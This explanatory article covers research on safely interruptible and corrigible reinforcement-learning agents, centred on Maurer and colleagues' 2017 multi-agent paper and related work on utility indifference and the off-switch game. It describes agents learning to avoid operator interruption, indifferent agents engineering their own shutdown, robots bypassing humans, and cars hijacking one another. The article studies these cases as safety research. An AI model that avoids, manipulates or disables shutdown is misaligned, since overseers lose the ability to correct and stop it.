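# Alexandre Maurer's multi-agent work in the literature on interruptible and corrigible AI

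## What it means for a learning agent to be safely interruptible

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error is safely interruptible if a human operator can override it while it learns and it still learns the behaviour that would be best if no override ever came again. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defined this property for a single agent learning alone in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer, all at the Swiss university EPFL, extended it to several agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Interruptibility* (2017), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the topic as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets its makers correct it, change it or switch it off without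 resisting or manipulating them.

Newspapers described the 2016 paper as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues call that description misleading, because installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". The difficulty is in the training, because an agent that loses reward whenever somebody stops it may learn to avoid situations where that happens.

Maurer is a computer scientist whose main field is distributed computing, especially networks that keep working when some members fail in arbitrary ways (Byzantine failures). He wrote his doctoral thesis on that subject in Paris in 2014, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alexandre Maurer*. He was a researcher at EPFL when the 2017 paper appeared and, according to EPFL's *Alexandre David Olivier Maurer* page, has since left. His publication list in dblp's *Alexandre Maurer* includes work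 on distributed learning and recommender systems from 2024 and 2025. The 2017 paper is his main contribution to the literature on interruptible agents. He also co-wrote a follow-up, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with Henrik Åslund, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui. It adds an adversary who tampers with what the agent perceives.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

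Many such agents keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is "greedy". Early in learning, a greedy agent can get stuck because it may never try the action that yields the most reward, so agents also explore. Under the common ε-greedy policy, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and acts greedily otherwise, and ε shrinks toward zero as learning goes on. The usual proofs that the Q-values become correct require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

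The 2016 paper's argument depends on the difference between two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. After each step, both rules move the Q-value of the action just taken part of the way toward a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the new state. For that value, Q-learning uses the highest Q-value available in the new state, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent performs next. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which means it can estimate the best behaviour while the agent follows another. Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including random moves.

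Åslund and colleagues illustrate the practical difference between Q-learning and Sarsa with a textbook example. An agent has to cross a grid from one southern corner to the other, and the southern edge is a cliff. While the exploration rate ε is still, say, 0.2, a Q-learner walks close to the edge and falls off fairly often. A Sarsa agent keeps its distance because its estimates include the chance of a random step over the edge. When exploration fades out, both agents learn equivalent policies. If the cliff is instead a zone where an operator interrupts the agent, the Sarsa agent learns to avoid interruption and the Q-learner does not.

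### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. Carrying boxes in has the higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot does better by staying in and sorting.

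The reward function here is correct, but the operator's interventions changed the task because the robot cannot distinguish them from other facts about the outdoors. The two authors want the agent to treat interventions as external to the task, or at least to act as though none will happen again.

One existing remedy was to adjust the agent's reward to compensate for an interruption. Armstrong proposed this in 2015, and Soares and colleagues used the same idea in their work on corrigibility. The 2016 paper leaves rewards and observations unchanged, although EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a news item on the 2017 paper, describes the 2016 solution as a reward weighted by the chance of rain. According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, deleting interrupted episodes from the agent's training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

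### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

The paper's proposal is to force a change in the agent's behaviour for a while, so that an interruption looks as if the agent had chosen to follow a different policy. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I, which determines from what has happened so far whether an interruption should begin (because a sensor finds the robot on the verge of a cliff, for instance, or because an operator sends a signal by remote control)
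- a number θ between 0 and 1, which may change over time
- an interruption policy, the fixed fallback behaviour, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion.

At each step the agent follows the fallback with probability θ × I, and its own "base" policy otherwise.

Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that a human presses it, and that θ is therefore part of the agent and not of its environment. During learning, θ starts below 1 so that the agent can explore. If the fallback took over every time the agent reached some state, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not learn their value. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise to 1 in the limit, so that the agent eventually obeys practically every press.

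The definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies for an agent that has learned under interruptions up to some moment, after which interruptions stop for good. One is the agent's base policy, and the other is the best possible policy. The loss is how much less discounted reward the agent would get from that moment on by following the base policy. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any fallback, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 under which this loss vanishes with time. In the strong version the loss itself tends to zero, while in the weak version only its average over time does, which allows for agents that must keep exploring forever. Both policies start from the history that the interrupted agent actually produced, because in a general environment an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo, and it would be unfair to compare it with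 one that never made them.

### A two-state example

The "best" policy for an interruptible agent could mean the one that collects the most reward when no interruptions occur, or the one that collects the most reward given that they do. A designer might naturally aim for the second. The paper proves that the first is safely interruptible, which follows almost immediately from the definition, and that the second in general is not.

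The proof of the second claim uses a world with two states and γ set to 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the agent to take b.

Always taking a earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2 if nobody interrupts. If θ is 0.5 or more, the agent still gets its first reward of 1, but the second is on average at most 0.5, which the discount halves to 0.25. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5 even if no further interruption occurs, so the total is at most 1.75. Staying in the first state and always taking b earns 0.9 at every step, or 1.8 in total, regardless of θ.

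| Behaviour | Value without interruptions | Value when θ is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 2 | at most 1.75 |
| Stay in the first state with b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore stay in the first state, where it cannot be interrupted. Measured against the uninterrupted task, it loses 0.2 at every moment. This loss never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition. The agent gives up a little reward to stay out of the operator's reach, without disabling a button or deceiving anybody. An operator who looked only at the record would think the robot had never needed interrupting.

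### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Training the agent without interruptions and adding the button afterwards could avoid the problem, but Orseau and Armstrong point out that this does not help with an agent that keeps learning in a changing environment. Their theorems concern interruptions during learning.

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, as the two-state world shows. Each time an interruption forces b in the second state, the agent correctly records that b gives no reward there. But when it updates the value of moving to the second state, it uses the best action there, which is a. The Q-value of a in the first state therefore converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and that of b to 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, however often the agent is interrupted. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each entry in its table, but not the value the entry converges to.

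Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. As θ approaches 1, that action in the second state is nearly always the forced b, which gives a reward of 0, and whatever follows is worth at most 1 after discounting. The Q-value of a in the first state therefore ends up no higher than about 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, while the Q-value of b stays at 1.8, so the Sarsa agent learns to avoid the second state.

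In the cliff example, Sarsa eventually finds the right policy because random exploration fades to nothing, and its effect on Sarsa's estimates fades with it. Interruptions, however, become more reliable as θ rises, so they distort the estimates permanently.

The paper's variant, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. The agent updates its table with an action drawn from its own base policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed. The quantity that the update estimates then no longer depends on the parameter θ, and the Q-values converge to those of an ordinary Sarsa agent that is never interrupted.

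These proofs require standard conditions: a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. They also require θ to rise slowly enough. One schedule that works sets ε to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to a state and c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. The chance that the agent escapes the interruption and then tries a particular action at random is at least proportional to the product of ε and 1 − θ, and so to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

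When c′ is 1, the agent ignores one button press in ten at its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred at its ten-thousandth. This is a serious drawback if the button is meant to keep a robot from going over a cliff. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), which proposes letting an interrupted agent believe that it is still earning reward, notes that the 2016 method works only if this parameter changes slowly enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who adapt the schedules to several agents, reply in effect that the slow pace covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster pace may work in practice.

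### How far the guarantee reaches

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent works through a list of all computable deterministic environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random. Two minor changes to its algorithm make it safely interruptible in the weak sense. Orseau and Armstrong present it as a counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that a highly capable agent need not resist shutdown, but not that such an agent will lack resistance by default. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent of this kind, is not a good candidate for the guarantee because it explores too little.

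The paper assumes that the operator has designed a correct reward function. Safe interruptibility brings the agent back to whatever behaviour the reward function favours, so an operator who interrupts because the reward function is wrong can keep interrupting, but the agent will learn nothing from the correction. The guarantee also concerns the limit of endless learning and sets no bound on how the agent behaves after a given number of steps.

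Åslund and colleagues add that the work up to 2018 assumed that the agent's perception was perfect and, implicitly, that an operator could interrupt the agent in any state. In their example, an agent mistakes a dangerous state for a harmless one and gets stuck where an operator cannot interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees. They are also unsure whether every learning algorithm has an easy repair like Sarsa's, and name policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as a doubtful case. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If the operator switches the robot off for an hour at two o'clock every night, the robot should not resist, but it should take the interruption into account and put its work in order beforehand, which an agent that acts as though no interruption will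 ever come cannot do.

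## What Maurer and his co-authors proved about several agents learning together

El Mhamdi and colleagues begin with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the first car and Bob in the second, which cannot overtake. Both cars learn by reinforcement, with a reward for travelling fast and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast with a wide gap between them. But Adam often takes over to brake as a precaution, except when Bob's car is right behind him and he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by tailgating, since the penalty for the short gap is small and Adam no longer slows both cars down. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he does not dare to because Bob's car is too close.

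Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the interruptions of Adam's. Maurer was describing this when he said in EPFL's press statement of 1 December 2017 that "the machines start learning from each other". Giving each car its own single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, would not solve the problem. That algorithm keeps a car's own interruptions out of its estimates, but Bob's car would still learn from Adam's braking as if it were a feature of the road, like a bend or a traffic light.

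The paper also considers a malicious Adam, who brakes to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. The four authors call such an operator Byzantine, a term used in Maurer's field of distributed computing, and want agents to learn properly even under such an operator. Their definition therefore covers every pattern of interruptions and every fallback behaviour.

### A definition without an optimal policy

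Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares what an agent has learned with the best possible policy. An agent among other agents has no best policy of its own, because the outcome of its actions depends on what the others do. The best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives, and Adam's car is also still learning. One substitute would be a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. But learning agents are not generally guaranteed to reach one, even in simple games.

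The authors therefore drop the requirement about the end result and impose one on each step of learning. A system of agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for any initiation function and any fallback:

- **Exploration continues.** Some sequence of θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption signal, rises to 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
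- **Updates do not depend on θ.** Given the current Q-values of all agents, the state and the action, the probabilities of an agent's next Q-values are the same whatever θ is. In symbols, P(next Q | all current Q, s, a, θ) = P(next Q | all current Q, s, a).

The action a in the second condition is whatever the agent's table has entries for. This is the combination of all the agents' actions for a joint action learner, but only the agent's own action for an independent learner. This difference determines which systems meet the condition.

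The second condition means that if the agents settle on Q-values that further learning leaves unchanged on average, those values would also have been stable without interruptions. However, interruptions can make agents visit some states and update some Q-values more often than others. Maurer and his co-authors admit that interruptions may therefore push the agents towards one equilibrium when several exist. If two driving habits were both stable for the cars, Adam's braking could determine which one they adopted.

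The theorems also use the idea of a "neutral" learning rule, one whose formula does not contain θ and whose data do not depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the Q-values are known. Q-learning and Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa are neutral. Ordinary Sarsa is not, because its data include the next action, which an interruption may have imposed.

### How slowly the agents must become obedient

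Theorem 1 states that the first condition can be met, and gives two schedules for θ and ε, the rate of random exploration. The first schedule depends on n, the number of times the agents have been in a state. For m agents, it sets ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m), where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1.

The proof of this schedule contains an error. For two agents the m-th root is the square root, so each agent follows the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong used for one. Each agent escapes its interruption and explores at random with a probability proportional to 1/n. Trying every combination of actions may require both agents to do this at the same step, which has a probability proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many terms it has, so the agents may try some combinations only a finite number of times. The supplement to the paper has n where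 the multiplication gives n², and the same error occurs for any number of agents.

Taking the 2m-th root instead of the m-th would repair the proof. The probability would then fall as 1/n, whose sum grows without limit, and for a single agent the schedule would match Orseau and Armstrong's, which uses a square root. But the agents would become obedient very slowly. With c′ equal to 1, θ reaches 0.9 only after about 10^(2m) visits to a state, which is 100 for one agent, 10,000 for two and 10²⁰ for ten.

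The second schedule sets ε to c/log t and θ to 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of time steps. The error doesn't affect this schedule, because log t grows so slowly that the sum of any fixed power of 1/log t is infinite. Suitable schedules therefore exist, and the later theorems still hold because they need only one. With c′ equal to 1, θ passes 0.9 after about 22,000 steps for any number of agents, but takes about 10⁴³ steps to reach 0.99.

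### Agents that see every action

According to Theorem 2, joint action learners with a neutral rule and a suitable exploration schedule have dynamic safe interruptibility. The short proof uses the fact that an interruption changes which actions the agents take, but the reward and the next state depend only on those actions and the current state. A joint action learner records each result under the full combination of actions, so θ does not affect the update. If Adam brakes, Bob's car records what happens when Adam brakes, and how often he brakes does not change that entry.

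This requires every agent to know exactly what all the others did at each step. It also requires very large tables, because ten agents with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions in every state.

The theorem covers how agents learn values, but not how they choose actions. Even if Bob's car knows the value of every combination of its own action and Adam's, it still has to choose its own action. If it does so by predicting from experience how often Adam will brake, the interruptions influence its behaviour again. Maurer and his co-authors say that the definition should then be extended so that every quantity the policy depends on meets the second condition. They suggest minimax for choosing actions, because an agent that prepares for the worst the others could do does not need to predict what they will do. In the version they cite, though, each agent has to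 know the others' Q-values.

### Agents that see only their own actions

Many practical systems use independent learners, which need much smaller tables. Theorem 3 shows that independent Q-learners fail the second condition, even in a game with a single state. In this game, two agents, a and b, each choose action 0 or action 1 at every step. Both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The operator tries to interrupt both agents at every step, and the fallback is action 0 for a and action 1 for b.

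Suppose that b currently prefers action 0 and explores at a rate of 0.2. It plays 0 with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, because half of its random choices are 0. Without interruptions, a's average reward is 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. If θ is 0.9, b chooses freely one time in ten, so it plays 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Now a's average reward is 0.09 for action 0 and 0.91 for action 1, so a learns to prefer action 1.

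Meanwhile, interruptions make a play 0 at least 90% of the time, so b still does best by preferring 0. Each agent has learned the best response to the other's fallback. If the interruptions then stopped, the agents would prefer different actions and earn only 0.18 per step, from random moves, until they learned better. Two agents that preferred the same action would earn 0.82.

The paper's proof uses the case in which b already prefers action 1. In that case, the probability that b plays 0 falls from ε/2 to (1 − θ) × ε/2, or from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same numbers. This drop does not change a's preference, but it violates the condition because it makes a's update depend on θ.

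### Dropping the interrupted steps

Independent learners fail because they cannot tell whether a partner chose an action or an operator forced it. Maurer and his co-authors solve this by signalling to every agent, at the end of each step and before it updates its Q-values, whether any agent was interrupted during that step. If one was, every agent drops the step from its data, which the authors call pruning. Theorem 4 states that independent learners that prune this way, with a neutral rule and a suitable exploration schedule, have dynamic safe interruptibility.

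In the matching game, pruning leaves only the steps at which both agents chose freely. Agent b plays 0 in 90% of those steps, so agent a's estimates return to their original values.

| Data that a learns from | Average reward for a's action 0 | Average reward for a's action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| θ = 0.9, all steps | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| θ = 0.9, interrupted steps pruned | 0.9 | 0.1 |

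The agents lose data because they discard every step at which any of them is interrupted. If two agents are each interrupted independently with probability 0.9, they keep only the 1% of steps at which neither is interrupted. Ten agents would keep one step in ten billion. The loss is far smaller if the operator interrupts rarely, or interrupts only one agent at a time.

Deleting data can also introduce a bias, as in an example from Armstrong that El Mhamdi and colleagues cite. An agent first chooses between two actions, a and b. Ignoring the discount, action b leads to a state worth 1/2. Action a leads to a state worth 1/3 on average, because from there the agent moves by chance to either a good state or a bad one. Action b is therefore better. Now suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and the agent deletes the whole episode each time. In the remaining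 episodes, action a always leads to the good state, so the agent estimates the value of a at 2/3. It switches to a, and as a result it reaches the bad state and is interrupted more often than before.

The paper's method avoids this because it removes single steps instead of whole episodes. An interruption takes effect before the agent acts, so whether a step stays in the data can depend on the state where it began but not on where it led. In Armstrong's example, the move into the bad state stays in the data because the interruption comes only afterwards, so the agent still learns how often action a leads there. It learns what the bad state is worth from the times it is not interrupted there, which is another reason θ must stay below 1 during learning.

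### What the reviewers questioned

NIPS, which accepted the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues, published three reviews of it. All three reviewers found the work well motivated, but one wrote that it covered "a very limited setting" and did not illustrate its practical implications. This reviewer pointed out that the analysis applied only to agents that store their Q-values in a table, while most applications need neural networks or other approximations. The reviewer also asked for at least some synthetic experiments and thought pruning seemed "overly strong".

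The final version still contains no experiments. Maurer and his co-authors argue that their definition is a good starting point for neural networks because it does not rely on proofs of convergence, which such networks generally lack. They expect that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest that training it more often on observations from periods when no agent had been interrupted for a long time would likely help.

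Another reviewer questioned a valid step in the proof of the lemma behind Theorem 4. The proof moves the probability that nobody was interrupted outside a sum over the other agents' actions, and the reviewer thought this probability had to depend on those actions. The proof uses the product rule to multiply the probability that nobody was interrupted by the probability of the others' actions given that nobody was. The first factor is the same in every term, so it can be moved outside the sum.

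The same reviewer noted that cars of different brands might not exchange information, in which case Bob's car would never receive the signal that Adam had braked. The authors accept this. They write in their conclusion that safe interruptibility "may not be achievable" for agents that do not communicate at all, and that cars would need some common rules of communication. In the same conclusion, however, they recommend the definition for "multi-agent systems that do not communicate". The two statements are compatible only if the agents share the interruption signal and nothing else.

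### How the new definition relates to the old one

This reviewer also asked whether dynamic safe interruptibility implies the original property, or vice versa. The main text of the final version does not answer this, but two simple examples show that neither property implies the other.

The first is an agent that explores on a suitable schedule but never changes its Q-values. Its next Q-values always equal its current ones, whatever θ is, so it meets both conditions of the new definition. It fails the original definition because its policy never becomes optimal unless its initial Q-values happen to be right. This example also limits what the authors can mean by "may not be achievable", since agents that never learn satisfy the new definition without any communication. An impossibility proof would also have to require that the agents learn something.

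In the opposite case, a single agent uses Sarsa for its first thousand steps and Q-learning from then on. Its early updates depend on θ, which violates the second condition. But Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting point, so the early distortion disappears and the agent is safely interruptible in the original sense.

The new definition protects the learning process but does not guarantee that the process leads to a good result. A year later, Åslund, Maurer and their colleagues wrote that the dynamic definition "relaxes the criterion of asymptotic optimality", and they listed convergence as an additional requirement for a safe agent.

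### The claim about the Terminator

In the publicity, Maurer claimed more than the theorems prove. He told EPFL that the method works regardless of how complicated the AI system is, how many robots it contains or how an operator interrupts them, and that it would give the same results even with the Terminator.

Within the paper's model, Maurer was right about the type of interruption, because the definition covers every initiation function and every fallback. The theorems also hold for any finite number of agents, although the exploration schedules and the loss of data from pruning can become impractical with as few as ten. His claim about complexity has much less support. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, tables of Q-values, an environment that the agents observe completely, and that every state can be reached from every other. A physical robot that learns with neural networks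 meets hardly any of these assumptions.

A second announcement, *Dynamic safe interruptibility a breakthrough in AI* (2017), from the EPFL research centre EcoCloud, says that the researchers added "forgetting" mechanisms for joint action learners. In the paper, however, independent learners have to forget, while joint action learners can keep all their data.

El Mhamdi was more cautious than Maurer in the same press statement. He said the system works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but that for safety reasons it could not run the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion without human supervision. He proposed first training the algorithm in a simulation of the buses and the city, then installing it in a real vehicle with a low exploration rate.

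## Agents that foresee being switched off

Safe interruptibility and pruning govern what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that can plan may not need to experience an interruption to recognize that its off switch threatens its goal. It can work this out in advance if it knows that it has an off switch and that it will achieve less once switched off. Whether it then interferes with the switch depends on its goal, so theorists model this case by giving an agent a goal and calculating its best move.

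### The shutdown problem and indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the shutdown problem for an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. The designers need a utility function under which the agent shuts down when they press a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. One simple approach gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down after a press. If the amount is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, for instance by deliberately doing something harmful.

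Indifference removes both incentives by making the two cases worth the same to the agent. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would have no reason to. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a correction after a press, equal to the utility it would have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. They prove that this agent will not give up any of its normal utility to change the chance of a press.

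The agent will also not give up anything to stay controllable. For example, if it writes the software for a set of construction machines, it will not accept any delay to make them obey the shutdown button.

Indifference also gives the agent an incentive to arrange its own shutdown when it would otherwise do badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value from watching the toss is 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, and the correction gives it the same 10 after a press. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected value from 5 to 10.

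### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what she values. It has three moves:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

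The human knows what the action is worth to her but cannot write it down for the robot.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. A human who never makes mistakes allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 6. The difference of 4 is the robot's incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot does not need a separate rule of obedience.

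If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, she allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p. That is 5 when p is 0.1 and 2 when p is 0.4. Acting at once is also worth 2, so the robot does better to bypass her when p is above 0.4.

This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action, so the robot defers only while the human is the better judge. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model of human error. Refusing to defer is sometimes appropriate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should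 not offer its passenger an off switch.

Designers could make a robot defer more readily by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. But the robot would also get less done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Whether a stop is evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Orseau and Armstrong's results "complementary" to their own. Their game shows when a robot's best policy is to let a human switch it off, and the 2016 theorems give conditions under which the interruption leaves its learning intact. A designer could want both properties, and they are compatible in practice when the reward function is right and the operator intervenes for reasons outside the task, such as the rain in the warehouse example.

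The game and the pruning approach differ on what an agent should conclude from a stop. In the worked example, where the human errs 10% of the time, a stop raises the probability that the action is bad from 0.4 to about 0.86. A learner that pruned the step would discard this evidence and might propose the same action the next day. But if the operator is malicious, the robot in the game learns the wrong lesson from every stop, while the pruning learner isn't misled. The game therefore suits a reliable operator and a doubtful reward function, and pruning suits the opposite case. If both were doubtful, the agent would need to know why the operator stopped it, and neither model includes reasons.

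The game also shows that an agent has a positive reason to keep its off switch only if the human's presses carry information. If the human decides by coin flip, waiting is worth 1 in the example, less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for such a random human is never better than the better of the other two moves, and they compare this with the indifference results.

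### Yudkowsky's criticism

In his article on the wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help with an agent that foresees one before anybody has ever stopped it. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems answer part of the first objection, because neither a Q-learner nor their ideal planning agent comes to avoid interruption. But both agents act as though they won't be interrupted again. The theorems don't cover an agent that includes future interruptions in its plans, which is the kind Yudkowsky worries about.

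His second objection applies even to a Q-learner, which has no reason to destroy the button to escape interruption but no reason to protect it either. If the fastest route across the warehouse crosses the button's cable, and the reward function has no penalty for driving over it, the robot will do so. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the AI wants to preserve the switch even when it can modify its own code.

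### Objections to the off-switch game

The game gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch, but only under several simplifying assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object to two of them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In their analysis of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's mistakes become rarer along a particular curve as the stakes rise.

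Wängberg and colleagues allow the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. They find that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. The original conclusion still holds, but the kind of mistake matters. In the worked example, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, if the human approves everything, and 0 if the human vetoes everything.

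A more serious problem arises when the designers give the robot the wrong model. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015 with an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent is unsure how to do that, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. In the off-switch game, an error could make the robot certain that a harmful action is worth +10. Waiting would then be worth 10(1 − p) and acting at once would be worth 10, so the robot would bypass any human who sometimes makes mistakes.

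In 2018, Ryan Carey examined a related weakness by relaxing the assumption that the human and the robot have exactly the same payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and they leave misspecified models to future work. They also note that the robot in their game gets information only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide.

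In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The code works on only one version of the human's operating system. The human knows which version she has, the assistant knows which version the code is for, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

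| Human's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the human gives the same answers as before and the average rises to 7/4. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

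If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision correctly and they would earn 2, so the assistant would again have reason to always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

### Racing cars on ice

Making each agent indifferent to its own interruptions is not enough when there are several agents. Armstrong shows this in *Indifference* (2019) with two self-driving racing cars. He adapted the example from a paper that is very probably the EPFL one, because that paper also has two self-driving cars and Armstrong developed his formalism with Henrik Åslund, who had written the 2018 follow-up with Maurer.

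The cars are preparing for a race on a tropical track but train on a cold one, where ice sometimes forms. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and adjusts its reward to make up for the loss, because learning to avoid ice would handicap it in the tropics. Car 2 then learns to force Car 1 onto the ice and starts winning. Car 1 doesn't try to avoid this, since the adjustment makes up for its loss. Later, Car 1 learns the same tactic.

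Armstrong's solution makes every agent indifferent to changes in the others' reward functions as well as its own. Whenever any reward function changes, each agent receives a correction equal to the reward it expected under the old set of functions minus the reward it expects under the new set, assuming that all agents act optimally in both cases.

Winning gives a reward of 1, and Car 2 starts with a 40% chance of winning, so its expected reward is 0.4. Forcing Car 1 onto the ice would make Car 2 certain to win and raise its expected reward to 1, but a correction of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 cancels the gain. Car 1's expected reward would fall from 0.6 to 0, so it would receive a correction of +0.6. With these corrections, neither car benefits from forcing itself or the other onto or off the ice.

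In the comments, David Manheim asked how designers would notice such interactions when they are less obvious than in the example. He saw them as a multi-agent form of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises for it. Armstrong disagreed, replying that standard indifference does exactly what its designers intended, and that indifference to other agents' interruptions is a separate property they have to build in. Manheim answered that agents were still hijacking one another, and that fixing this should also help with the wider problem. Armstrong asked whether his design did not already provide a fix.

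Manheim called it a step in the right direction but raised three further objections. First, the design assumes an agreed notion of optimal behaviour and, he thought, a unique optimum. Second, the designers need to know a great deal about every agent, so a newcomer could break the existing agents' indifference. Anyone able to calculate another agent's reward function might also be able to hijack that agent. Third, the corrections depend on how the other agents would have reasoned in situations that never occur. The discussion ends without a reply from Armstrong.

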